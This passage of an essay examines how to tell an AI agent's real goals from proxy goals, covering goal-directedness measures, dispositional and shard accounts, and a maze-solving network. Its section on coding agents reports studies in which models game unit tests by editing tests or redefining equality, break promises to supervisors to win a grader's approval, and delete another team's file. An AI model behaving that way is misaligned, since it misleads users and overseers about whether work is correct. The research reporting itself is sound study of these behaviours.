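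MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the measure applies to one distribution of situations at a time. They suggest that changing the environment may distinguish "true" goals from spurious ones, because true goals should continue to predict the behaviour. This is sensible, but the goal of reaching the lamp would continue to predict the robot's behaviour and the goal of reaching the charger would not, even when the robot is only misinformed. The suggestion would work here only if one of the changes corrected the robot's belief, for example by giving it the better sensor.

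A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Grokking the intentional stance* raises a more general version of this problem. The commenter asks why the intentional stance, even if it has predicted a system well in every situation so far, should keep doing so in a very different one. The concern is with AI systems that might cause human extinction, which no past observation could include. Someone replies that we can demand a description that also predicts new situations, but agrees that finding one requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

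The measure also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is connected to an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the decision scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. They call such variables *pseudo-terminal goals*. For example, if pressing the switch helps the robot to charge only by lighting the lamp, the robot's decision will score at least as high for lighting the lamp as for charging.

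### Taking the agent's beliefs into account

Calculating the scores in the environment the robot believes it is in removes the mistake about the misinformed robot, but it ties the two goals again, as they were in training. If the robot believes that the charger is always under the lamp, it expects to find the charger by walking to the lamp. "Reach the charger" then scores 0.69 in testing too, the same as "reach the lamp".

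We also had to specify the robot's beliefs for the calculation. McGregor and colleagues show that the results mean very little if we can choose those beliefs freely. They describe an agent by a single mathematical object that contains both the environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The agent tries to maximize the chance that success happens at least once. They prove that for every deterministic policy, some combination of beliefs and goal makes that policy the only optimal one. For instance, we can always say the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible.

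McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find this description useful. But their framework only determines which descriptions are consistent, and they acknowledge that it leaves out Dennett's idea that some are more productive than others. They suspect that limits on what an agent can remember and compute explain this difference.

Dennett's rules would exclude the absurd description, because nothing in the system's experience could have led it to such a belief. They do not exclude the plausible description that causes the problem, in which the robot expects the charger to be under the lamp.

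What an agent seems to believe can depend on what we think it wants, so we can't simply establish its beliefs first and then look for its goal. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step but can't tell whether it did. At the next step, action A will succeed if the first step succeeded, and action B will succeed if it failed. An agent that only wants to succeed once should choose B, since A would help only if it had already succeeded. An observer who thought the agent wanted to succeed as often as possible would conclude from this choice that it expected to have failed, even though it could know that this was unlikely.

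Independent evidence of the system's beliefs would be better. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reconstructs GPT-OSS-20B's representation of a maze. This representation accounted for 88.4% of the model's wrong moves in mazes with few walls, but only 37.4% in mazes with the most walls.

The researchers then treated the model as uncertain about its own position and the goal's, allowing several possibilities for each. A larger share of its moves were correct than in the real maze, but some of this improvement is automatic, because more possible positions give each move more chances to be correct. This is a mild version of the freedom that McGregor and colleagues describe.

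The model also may not act on the picture at all. The researchers replaced the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had read the picture, with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This did not change the model's choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain other points, such as the text of the maze itself. They describe these experiments as preliminary, but for now the reconstructed maze is better evidence of what information the model has than of what it relies on.

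An agent's behaviour alone can sometimes reveal a lot about its model of the world. The proof in *General agents contain world models* includes a method for extracting this model from the agent's policy. The method works even if the agent often fails, provided its goals require enough steps. It guarantees nothing useful for an agent that can manage only single-step goals.

Even for more capable agents, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that the extracted model may be one that "merely rationalizes the observed behavior". It proves that if an agent performs badly at its goals in the real environment, one can construct a different model of the environment in which the same policy performs well.

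### Objections to measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the formal model an observer has chosen, rather than a property of the system. They direct several of their objections at MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and continue the mouse example.

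If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good for getting it, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The same is true if the mouse will end up in the same place whichever way it goes, or if we replace it with a stone that can't move.

MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, so the measure doesn't wrongly attribute a desire for cheese to the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally directed at the cheese. This is correct, but it is a problem only if we take a score of 0 to mean that the goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. We should read the charger's score of 0 the same way. When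 the charger's position is independent of the lamp, the robot's first choice cannot improve its chances of reaching the charger, so that choice is not evidence of whether the robot wants the charger.

A different measure deals with these cases by separating what an agent can do from what it tries to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

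(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the agent's capabilities − random performance).

An agent that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A model's capabilities are measured by testing it separately on the parts of a task.

In one task, a language model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate how well it would do if it measured as carefully when building the tower. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times,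 but measured each one only once before going ahead. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, did not make full use of their capabilities, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory handle the stone and similar cases. The formula gives no answer for a stone, because a stone does as well as it possibly can and no better than chance, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. The same happens in the robot's test if the robot cannot see the charger from the middle of the corridor, since its actual, random and best possible chances of choosing the right end are then all one half. Leaving the result undefined seems more honest than reporting 0.

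If the robot has the better sensor and a separate test shows that it can tell where the charger is, its best possible performance rises to 1. A robot that still walks to the lamp every time then scores (½ − ½) / (1 − ½) = 0 for reaching the charger, and we can no longer explain the score by saying that it doesn't know where the charger is. But the measure would not identify the lamp as the goal unless we tested for that goal too. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goals stated in their prompts, and they note that a low score may reflect another goal the model acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short.

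Rajcic and Søgaard next object that one can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether the condition belongs there. For example, the mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or just to have it.

The usual reply is that we can create a situation in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and that if there is no such situation, we rarely need to choose between them. This works well when experiments are easy to run, but it doesn't settle which description to use in the meantime, and the measure itself can give the wrong one a higher score. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for a small grid in which the agent earned a reward for reaching any square in a goal region. As they enlarged the region, the policies' scores for that reward fell, because reaching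 the region became easier and so provided less evidence. The policies still scored highly for reaching the few goal squares nearest to the start, so they fitted this narrower goal better even though they were, by construction, the best policies for reaching the whole region.

The remaining objection is that other agents may have goals too. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best response depends on which. Because each mouse's best action depends on how the other makes its decisions, neither has a fixed environment in which to calculate a score. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their division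 between agents and devices.

When the other agent follows a fixed rule, we can treat it as part of the environment. The partner that led the sphere-visiting agent the wrong way fits this description, because it was a scripted bot and did not react to being followed. Two robots that had each learned to take account of the other would not. If one walked to the lamp to draw its rival away from the charger, "reach the lamp" would predict its first move perfectly.

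## Dispositional accounts

If the lamp and the charger are always together, the goals "reach the lamp" and "reach the charger" predict the robot's behaviour equally well. There may still be a fact about which one the robot would walk towards if someone separated them. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. For example, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Some philosophers think having a goal is also a disposition. If so, the robot could already have one of the two goals during training, before anyone has tested which.

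### Wanting as a tendency to act

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an influential dispositional account from Robert Stalnaker (1984). According to Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

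The condition about true beliefs allows an agent to want something while acting on a false belief about how to get it. A robot might walk to the lamp because it believes the charger is there. It would reach the charger if that belief were true, so it can count as wanting the charger even when it arrives and finds no charger.

The phrase "whatever they are" matters too, because a desire should survive a change of belief. If the robot's belief were true, its walk would take it to both the lamp and the charger, so this case alone suggests that it wants both. Suppose the robot came to believe that the charger was at the other end of the corridor. If it would then walk away from the lamp, it has a tendency to get to chargers and no separate tendency to get to lamps.

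Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader view, on which a belief is a cluster of dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences. The idea extends naturally to desires. Someone who wants a drink tends to go to the kitchen, but also to notice glasses, to think about what is in the fridge and to enjoy the drink. Schwitzgebel treats a being with only part of the cluster as a borderline case. This seems to fit the sign-tracking rats, which will work to get the lever but in some experiments keep approaching it even when they lose the food by doing so. If robots have no conscious experiences, the view would also make every robot a borderline case at best.

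Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that Stalnaker's view and the intentional stance differ mainly in emphasis, because both are about how an agent would act in a variety of circumstances, and neither requires any particular inner structure. That difference matters for proxy goals, though. On a dispositional account, equal scores for both goals in training mean only that training gave the robot no occasion to show which one it had. The robot's goal might also be too complicated for any observer to guess, since the account doesn't require that anyone be able to predict the robot.

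### Persistence and plasticity

Scientists and philosophers were looking for distinguishing features of goal-directed behaviour long before Stalnaker. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system uses signals from its goal to correct its course, as a target-seeking torpedo does. Ten years later, R. B. Braithwaite emphasised that goal-directed behaviour reaches the same end in many different circumstances.

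Ernest Nagel combined the ideas of *plasticity* and *persistence* in 1977, as Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that when something disturbs the system, it compensates and so keeps going towards the goal. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.

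A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Nagel added a requirement to exclude things that simply follow a physical law in this way, but Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure.

These marks exclude an agent that replays a memorised sequence of moves, but they are less useful for telling a goal from a cue. Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright concluded that constant light was their goal. Okasha adds that light is the main cue for the movement, and that the benefit is probably something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. The plankton would respond to a lamp in the same way whether we called the light their goal or their cue to a safe depth.

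Plasticity can also make an animal seem to plan when it does not. *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to study the terrain before they set out. Okasha cites experiments showing that they follow a simple rule, choosing their direction at each moment based on whether they can see horizontal lines.

Another problem, which Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959, is that the object of a goal may not exist. A cat can wait at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat can't receive signals from a mouse that isn't there, or reduce its distance to it. Okasha's example is a salmon returning to a stream that has dried up.

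The missing object is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use feedback to identify proxy goals. Suppose someone has taken the charger out of the building and the robot walks to the lamp. Only the lamp is sending the robot signals, so a definition based on feedback would count the lamp as its goal, even if the robot was looking for the charger. Stalnaker's definition avoids this because it depends on what the robot's actions would achieve if its beliefs were true.

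Okasha concludes that a system's actual behavior leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. Considering what the system would do in other circumstances might help, but Okasha prefers to look for inner states that represent the goal.

### Tests for cues, means and ends

The table lists five changes an experimenter could make and what each kind of agent would tend to do in response. The feature is the lamp and the target is the charger. As before, the predictions apply to an agent that notices the change and has some other way to act.

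| Change | Uses the feature as a cue | Seeks it as a means | Seeks it as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route to the feature | Finds another route, if it still expects the target there | Finds another route | Finds another route |
| Show the agent the target, away from the feature | Goes straight to the target | Still brings the feature about, if the target depends on it | Still goes after the feature |
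| Make the feature useless for reaching the target | Stops using it | Stops seeking it | Keeps seeking it |
| Supply the feature free | Keeps looking for the target | Skips a step and goes on to the target | Stops, because it has what it wanted |
| Let the agent tamper with the feature | Has no reason to | Tampers if a fake would still help | Tampers if that is the easiest way to get it |

Blocking the route distinguishes all three from a habit but does not distinguish them from one another. Making the feature useless uses the same logic as outcome devaluation in rats and the example of the key with no door.

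Tampering with a feature is evidence that an agent wants the feature itself, as a means or as an end, and isn't just using it for information. A driver who checks the fuel gauge to find out how much petrol is left has no reason to bend the needle to "full", because the car would still stop and the driver would no longer know when. Someone selling a car may turn back the mileage counter because a low reading helps to get a better price. Someone who just liked to see the fuel needle at "full" would bend it.

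Interfering with a gauge is evidence of wanting the reading only if it makes the gauge less accurate, since a driver whose gauge is stuck at "empty" may well open it up to fix it.

We could apply this to the robot by giving it a second lamp that it can carry. If its goal is to be under a lamp, it could hang the new lamp over itself instead of walking to the old one. It would have no reason to do that if it uses lamps to find chargers.

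### Coding agents and their tests

AI agents that write software often face this situation. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing the tests usually correlates with correctness, and an agent can use the test results to decide what to fix. But it can often also edit the tests, or write incorrect code that passes them.

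Coding differs from CoinRun in that training often rewards the proxy itself, which is passing tests, when the developers wanted correct code. An agent that sought to pass the tests would therefore be pursuing what training rewarded.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tests that no correct program could pass, to measure how often the agents game tests. They made two versions of each of two existing task sets, one of 103 self-contained programming problems and the other of 349 repairs to real software projects. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added another that contradicted it. They discarded any repair task if the original solution or the unchanged code could pass the altered tests.

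The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, learning after each attempt which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counted as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only three of the 103 one-off programming problems (2.9%).

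Some of this cheating is weak evidence that the agents wanted to pass. An agent that treats tests as information about what the user wants may trust a wrong test, just as the robot trusts the lamp. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a wrong test by saying that this kept the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up the excuse or misunderstood the task. Mistaken trust explains cheating on the conflicting tests less well, because no reading of the specification satisfies both tests.

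The method of cheating also matters. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a test that wrongly required two things to be different so that it required them to be the same. This broke the instructions, but it also corrected the test. GPT-5, by contrast, passed a pair of contradictory tests by creating an object that counted as equal to any piece of text. Those tests could no longer show whether the code was right, so an agent that wanted them for information would have no reason to do this.

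On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, in over 79% of cases. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also wrote code that recognised particular tests, changed its answer when called again, or redefined equality, using each method in more than 14% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 cheated at similar overall rates, 50% and 54%, but GPT-5's cheating is better evidence of a tendency to pursue passing tests because its methods were more varied.

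### What the instructions change

If a user tells an agent to pass the tests, passing becomes part of the job. An agent that games them may then be trying to pass as a means of doing what it was told. Zhong and colleagues tried several sets of instructions on the conflicting programming problems. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and still did when the instructions left out the words about passing. But when the instructions said to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to write code around it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

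GPT-5 therefore seems to have assumed that users wanted the tests passed, and to have dropped that assumption when told otherwise. If it sought passes for their own sake, it did so only weakly, since an instruction was enough to override it. The case that o3 was doing more than trying to obey users is stronger.

Under the same strict wording, GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting repairs. But an agent that stopped and explained the problem still had to complete its turns and would be told again that its submission had failed. When the researchers let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. An agent whose main goal was to pass would have had no reason to flag the task.

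In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. They may have wanted to pass the tests only to have their work accepted. Consistent with this, nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labelled as accepted. But most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is a poor way to seek acceptance, so some of them were probably just following an example.

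Forbidding a particular cheat is similar to blocking an agent's usual route to its goal. An agent that still wants to pass should look for another cheat, while one that has understood what the user wants should avoid other cheats too. Efroni (2026) built a test of this kind in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planting exploits that software can detect automatically and varying how much the prompt reveals about them.

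An agent might also seek to pass because it believes that passing earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on unreleased versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores the model in training) rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

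A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version mostly kept its promise when honesty was rewarded, even though the documents then said that the leaders wanted the task finished. When it broke a promise to finish the task, it seems to have done so largely to get the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether it wanted approval for its own sake, because a model that wanted approval only to avoid being modified would behave in the same way.

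By late 2026, agents differed widely in how often they cheated. The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance.

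However, the figures don't show how often agents seek a high score, because Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating. One is tampering with the scorer, which is the relevant kind here. Another is crossing a boundary. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, but it may only have wanted to free up space. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. Both definitions of cheating are reasonable, but they cover rule-breaking in pursuit of almost any goal.

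### Could a lookup table have goals?

Imagine a machine with no inner workings except an enormous table listing what to do after every possible sequence of observations. If someone filled in the table by copying a robot that wants the charger, the machine would have all the robot's dispositions to act, but many people find it absurd to say that it wants anything. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

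One reply is that no such machine could exist. If a robot can observe any of ten things at each step, a table covering every possible sequence of 20 steps needs 10²⁰ entries. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) makes a similar point about a network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello, which has far too many positions for the network to have memorised. The behaviour of a real system that relies on shortcuts should therefore reveal them somewhere, as it did with the *Portia* spiders.

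This reply is good enough for interpreting experiments, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle. A dispositionalist can accept that the table would have goals, since we would have every practical reason to treat it as we treat the robot. The alternative is to require more than dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a system with beliefs and desires needs inner representations as well as stable tendencies to act, which would probably exclude the table.

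### Defining belief and desire together

Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief and belief in terms of desire. This is not a mistake in itself, since we can sometimes work out two unknowns together that we cannot work out separately. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a complete list of an agent's dispositions to act would fit many combinations of beliefs and desires.

A dispositionalist can reply that beliefs and desires also differ in what changes them. Evidence that the charger has moved should change where the robot believes the charger is, but not whether the robot wants it. We can therefore change a belief and watch what happens to the behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues did.

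Their work also shows how hard it is to change only one belief. In an early attempt, they described the preferences of only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leaders must want to comply, and adopted the style, so it looked as if it cared about European law. Describing two authorities with opposite preferences solved this problem. But the reply still assumes that evidence can change beliefs, so a robot that could never learn where the charger was would remain a hard case.

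### Which situations count

Nobody has said how wide a range of situations an agent's tendency has to cover before it amounts to a goal. Under similarly strict instructions, GPT-5 gamed the one-off tests in most of the software repairs but in almost none of the programming problems. It looks like an agent that seeks to pass tests if we count only the repairs, but not if we count only the programming problems.

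Ordinary dispositions are vague in the same way. A glass is fragile even though it would survive a fall onto a pillow, and we can call it fragile without listing the surfaces that would break it. With a trained agent, however, we often care most about the unusual situations. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and limit their claims to the tasks they tested. An experiment can establish a claim of this kind, though people usually mean more than this when they say what an agent's goal is.

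We also have to exclude situations that would turn the agent into a different one, such as retraining the CoinRun agent with randomly placed coins. Instructions don't change a model's parameters, so GPT-5's restraint under the strict wording is as much a part of its dispositions as its cheating under the loose one. Højmark and colleagues' method is an intermediate case. It alters the parameters to change a belief, so the results reveal the original model's dispositions only if the extra training left the model's goals unchanged.

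## Shard accounts and evidence from inside the network

GPT-5 gamed tests so much more often on some kinds of task than on others that a single goal describes its behaviour poorly. *Shard theory*, proposed by Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others in 2022, predicts that this will often be true of trained agents. It holds that the different influences on an agent's behaviour are computations inside its network, so researchers can look for them there and test the effects of changing them.

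### Several influences in one agent

LessWrong's *Shard Theory* defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" in neural networks, biological or artificial. When a shard's activity leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, so the shard becomes more likely to activate on similar inputs.

Turner and Pope's example is a baby who gets reward from drinking juice and develops a juice shard. When the baby sees a pouch of juice, the shard activates and "bids" for plans that the baby expects to lead to juice. Other shards bid for other plans, and what the baby does depends on all the bids.

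An agent like this needn't have one overall goal. Introducing an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". On the second view, attributing a proxy goal to an agent means only that at least one influence on its decisions steers it towards the correlated feature in some situations. Another influence may be steering it towards the intended goal at the same time.

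Nobody has yet defined precisely where one shard ends and the next begins, or how to recognise one in a network. Behaviour that varies with context is weak evidence for shards, since most theories allow for it. Stronger evidence would be variation that an agent with one simple goal would not show.

### Triggers and targets

I will call whatever activates a shard its *trigger*, and whatever the shard steers towards its *target*.

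 A correlated feature can be either one.

Suppose the robot has the better sensor and can see the charger from the middle of the corridor. One possible shard makes it go to the charger whenever it sees a lit lamp. Another makes it go to the lamp whenever its battery is low. If the lamp was always lit in training, the battery always low and the charger always under the lamp, both shards would have produced the same walk. The robot relies on the lamp in either case, because removing the lamp would change what it does. But if we move the lamp to the other end of the corridor, a robot with the first shard still walks to the charger, while a robot with the second walks to the lamp.

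A trigger is a kind of cue, but it need not indicate where anything is. The meaningless tag that made a language model search the web was a trigger. A feature can also trigger one shard and be the target of another, which may have happened in the best-studied test of the theory.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. A paper of the same title by most of the same people (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives fuller results. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives an image of the whole maze at every step. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In training, reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. The cheese was always somewhere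 in the 5-by-5 region at the top right during training, but it could be anywhere in testing.

The image shows the whole maze, so the mouse doesn't need to go to the corner to find out where the cheese is. In this respect it is like the robot with the better sensor. Yet it often went to the top right instead of to the cheese, and in one maze it did this when the cheese was only three squares away.

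Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. Many have a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The researchers excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region, leaving 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

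They then tested whether eleven properties of the maze could improve on that figure, first one at a time and then together:

| Property of the maze | Accuracy on its own | Result when combined with others |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner square | 77.3% | Kept |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | Kept |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | Kept, with less confidence |
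| Straight-line distance from cheese to 5-by-5 region | 77.5% | Dropped as unstable |
| Steps from cheese to corner square or to region | 73.2% and 73.5% | Dropped as unstable |
| Distance from decision square to corner square or region (four versions) | 70.8% to 71.2% | Dropped, worse than always predicting "cheese" |
| Distance of cheese from the bottom left of the grid | 71.3% | Dropped, worse than always predicting "cheese" |

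The three retained properties predict the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as any of these three distances increases. The unstable properties correlate so strongly with the others that their apparent effect could reverse depending on which other properties were included in the calculation.

The original essay included a fourth property, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. Puzzlingly, the mouse appeared more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was further away. A reader warned that correlated properties can produce misleading results like this, and the team concluded after later analysis that the effect was a statistical artefact.

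Of the three remaining factors, the cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Leaving it out reduces the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse takes a four-square detour to get the cheese, and another in which it won't take a two-square detour because the cheese is further from the corner.

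The number of steps to the cheese would matter to any agent that prefers reward sooner. A separate effect of straight-line distance would be more surprising, because a mouse can't walk through walls. It would mean that the mouse responds partly to how close the cheese looks. Turner had predicted this from shard theory before the project began, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the three. On a second set of 10,000 mazes, leaving out straight-line distance made no difference. Mini and colleagues also checked thirteen networks with training regions of different sizes. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one, while the other two properties had the expected effect in all thirteen.

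### More than two goals

In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues first thought it had one shard for cheese and another for the corner, and dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later corrected themselves, writing that the agent's goals "are richer than just" going to the top right and going to the cheese. In later tests in an empty maze, with no walls or cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner, and had no consistent direction in the middle.

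The corner is also an unusual proxy goal because it did not fully match the intended goal even in training. The cheese could be in any free square of the 5-by-5 region, so a mouse that went to the region without then going to the cheese would often have missed the reward. The two goals matched completely only for a different network, which Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the top-right square.

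The corner seems to have two roles. It is a target, since the mouse goes roughly there when the cheese has little influence. The cheese's closeness to the corner also acts as a trigger, making the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese. We would expect this if training had strengthened cheese-seeking only in situations where the cheese was near the corner. Asking whether the mouse's goal is the cheese or the corner leaves out the corner's role in triggering cheese-seeking.

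### Editing the channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to positions in the maze. The researchers watched these channels while moving the cheese around and found eleven that seemed to track it. One of these, channel 55, has positive numbers where the cheese is and negative numbers elsewhere.

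To test whether these channels affect the mouse by tracking the cheese, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, plus a little other information that affects the mouse's move.

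The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

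They also recorded the layer's activity at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it throughout the run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, though adding it had no effect. The same vector worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

The researchers made a similar vector for the top-right corner by altering a maze so that the mouse could get further into the top right, and again taking the difference in activity. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

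### A motivation or a belief?

Turner and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the essay asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, one would expect the belief to change and the motivation to stay the same.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains the cheese. Changing the network's record of where the cheese is would then count as changing part of the motivation. Any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, so one of them can merely record a position. A second reply was that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which makes them more than copies of one record.

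The commenter accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. An agent with complicated plans might react to a false belief in many ways, so no such edit would reliably make it put red balls in a blue basket, for example. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts that allow this kind of control.

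The researchers are right that motivations are made of simple operations, but so are beliefs, and the two can still have different functions. A belief about where the cheese is should be available for any purpose, while a motivation to seek cheese should affect only what the agent does about the cheese.

The maze network can't show this difference clearly, because it uses the cheese's position for only one thing. We could train another mouse to approach the cheese when the maze has a green border and avoid it when the border is red, then edit its cheese-tracking channels to mark an empty square. The mouse should approach that square in green mazes and avoid it in red ones if the channels carry a belief about where the cheese is, but approach it in both if they directly produce attraction. If a different edit made the mouse avoid the cheese in green mazes, wherever the cheese was, without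 affecting the channels that track it, whatever that edit changed would be a better candidate for a motivation. As with other retraining, the result would apply to the original network only if both networks used their channels in the same way.

The existing results fit the belief reading better. The edited mouse sometimes ignores the marked place, just as the ordinary mouse sometimes ignores real cheese, and both do so more often when the place or cheese is far from the route to the corner. If the edit directly created a desire to go to the marked place, its effect need not depend on that distance. Mini and colleagues also point out that subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, although the mouse behaves differently in a few mazes.

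The same doubt applies to the corner vector. The researchers suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But they made it by opening a route further into the corner, so it may instead make the network respond as though such a route existed.

### The value head and agents with several targets

Later tests on the maze network found that, in an empty maze, nearby cheese strongly affected the mouse's direction but distant cheese had almost no effect. Yet simple classifiers could detect the cheese from the activity of most layers with perfect accuracy, wherever the mouse was. A failure to register distant cheese is therefore probably not why the mouse ignores it.

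The cheese changed the network's activity most in a late layer that feeds the *value head*, the equivalent of the critic in CoinRun. The effect was greatest when the mouse was beside the cheese and had mostly faded about four squares away along the diagonal. This looks like a shard that values nearby cheese, though the value head, like the critic, may only be predicting reward, whatever the mouse is trying to do.

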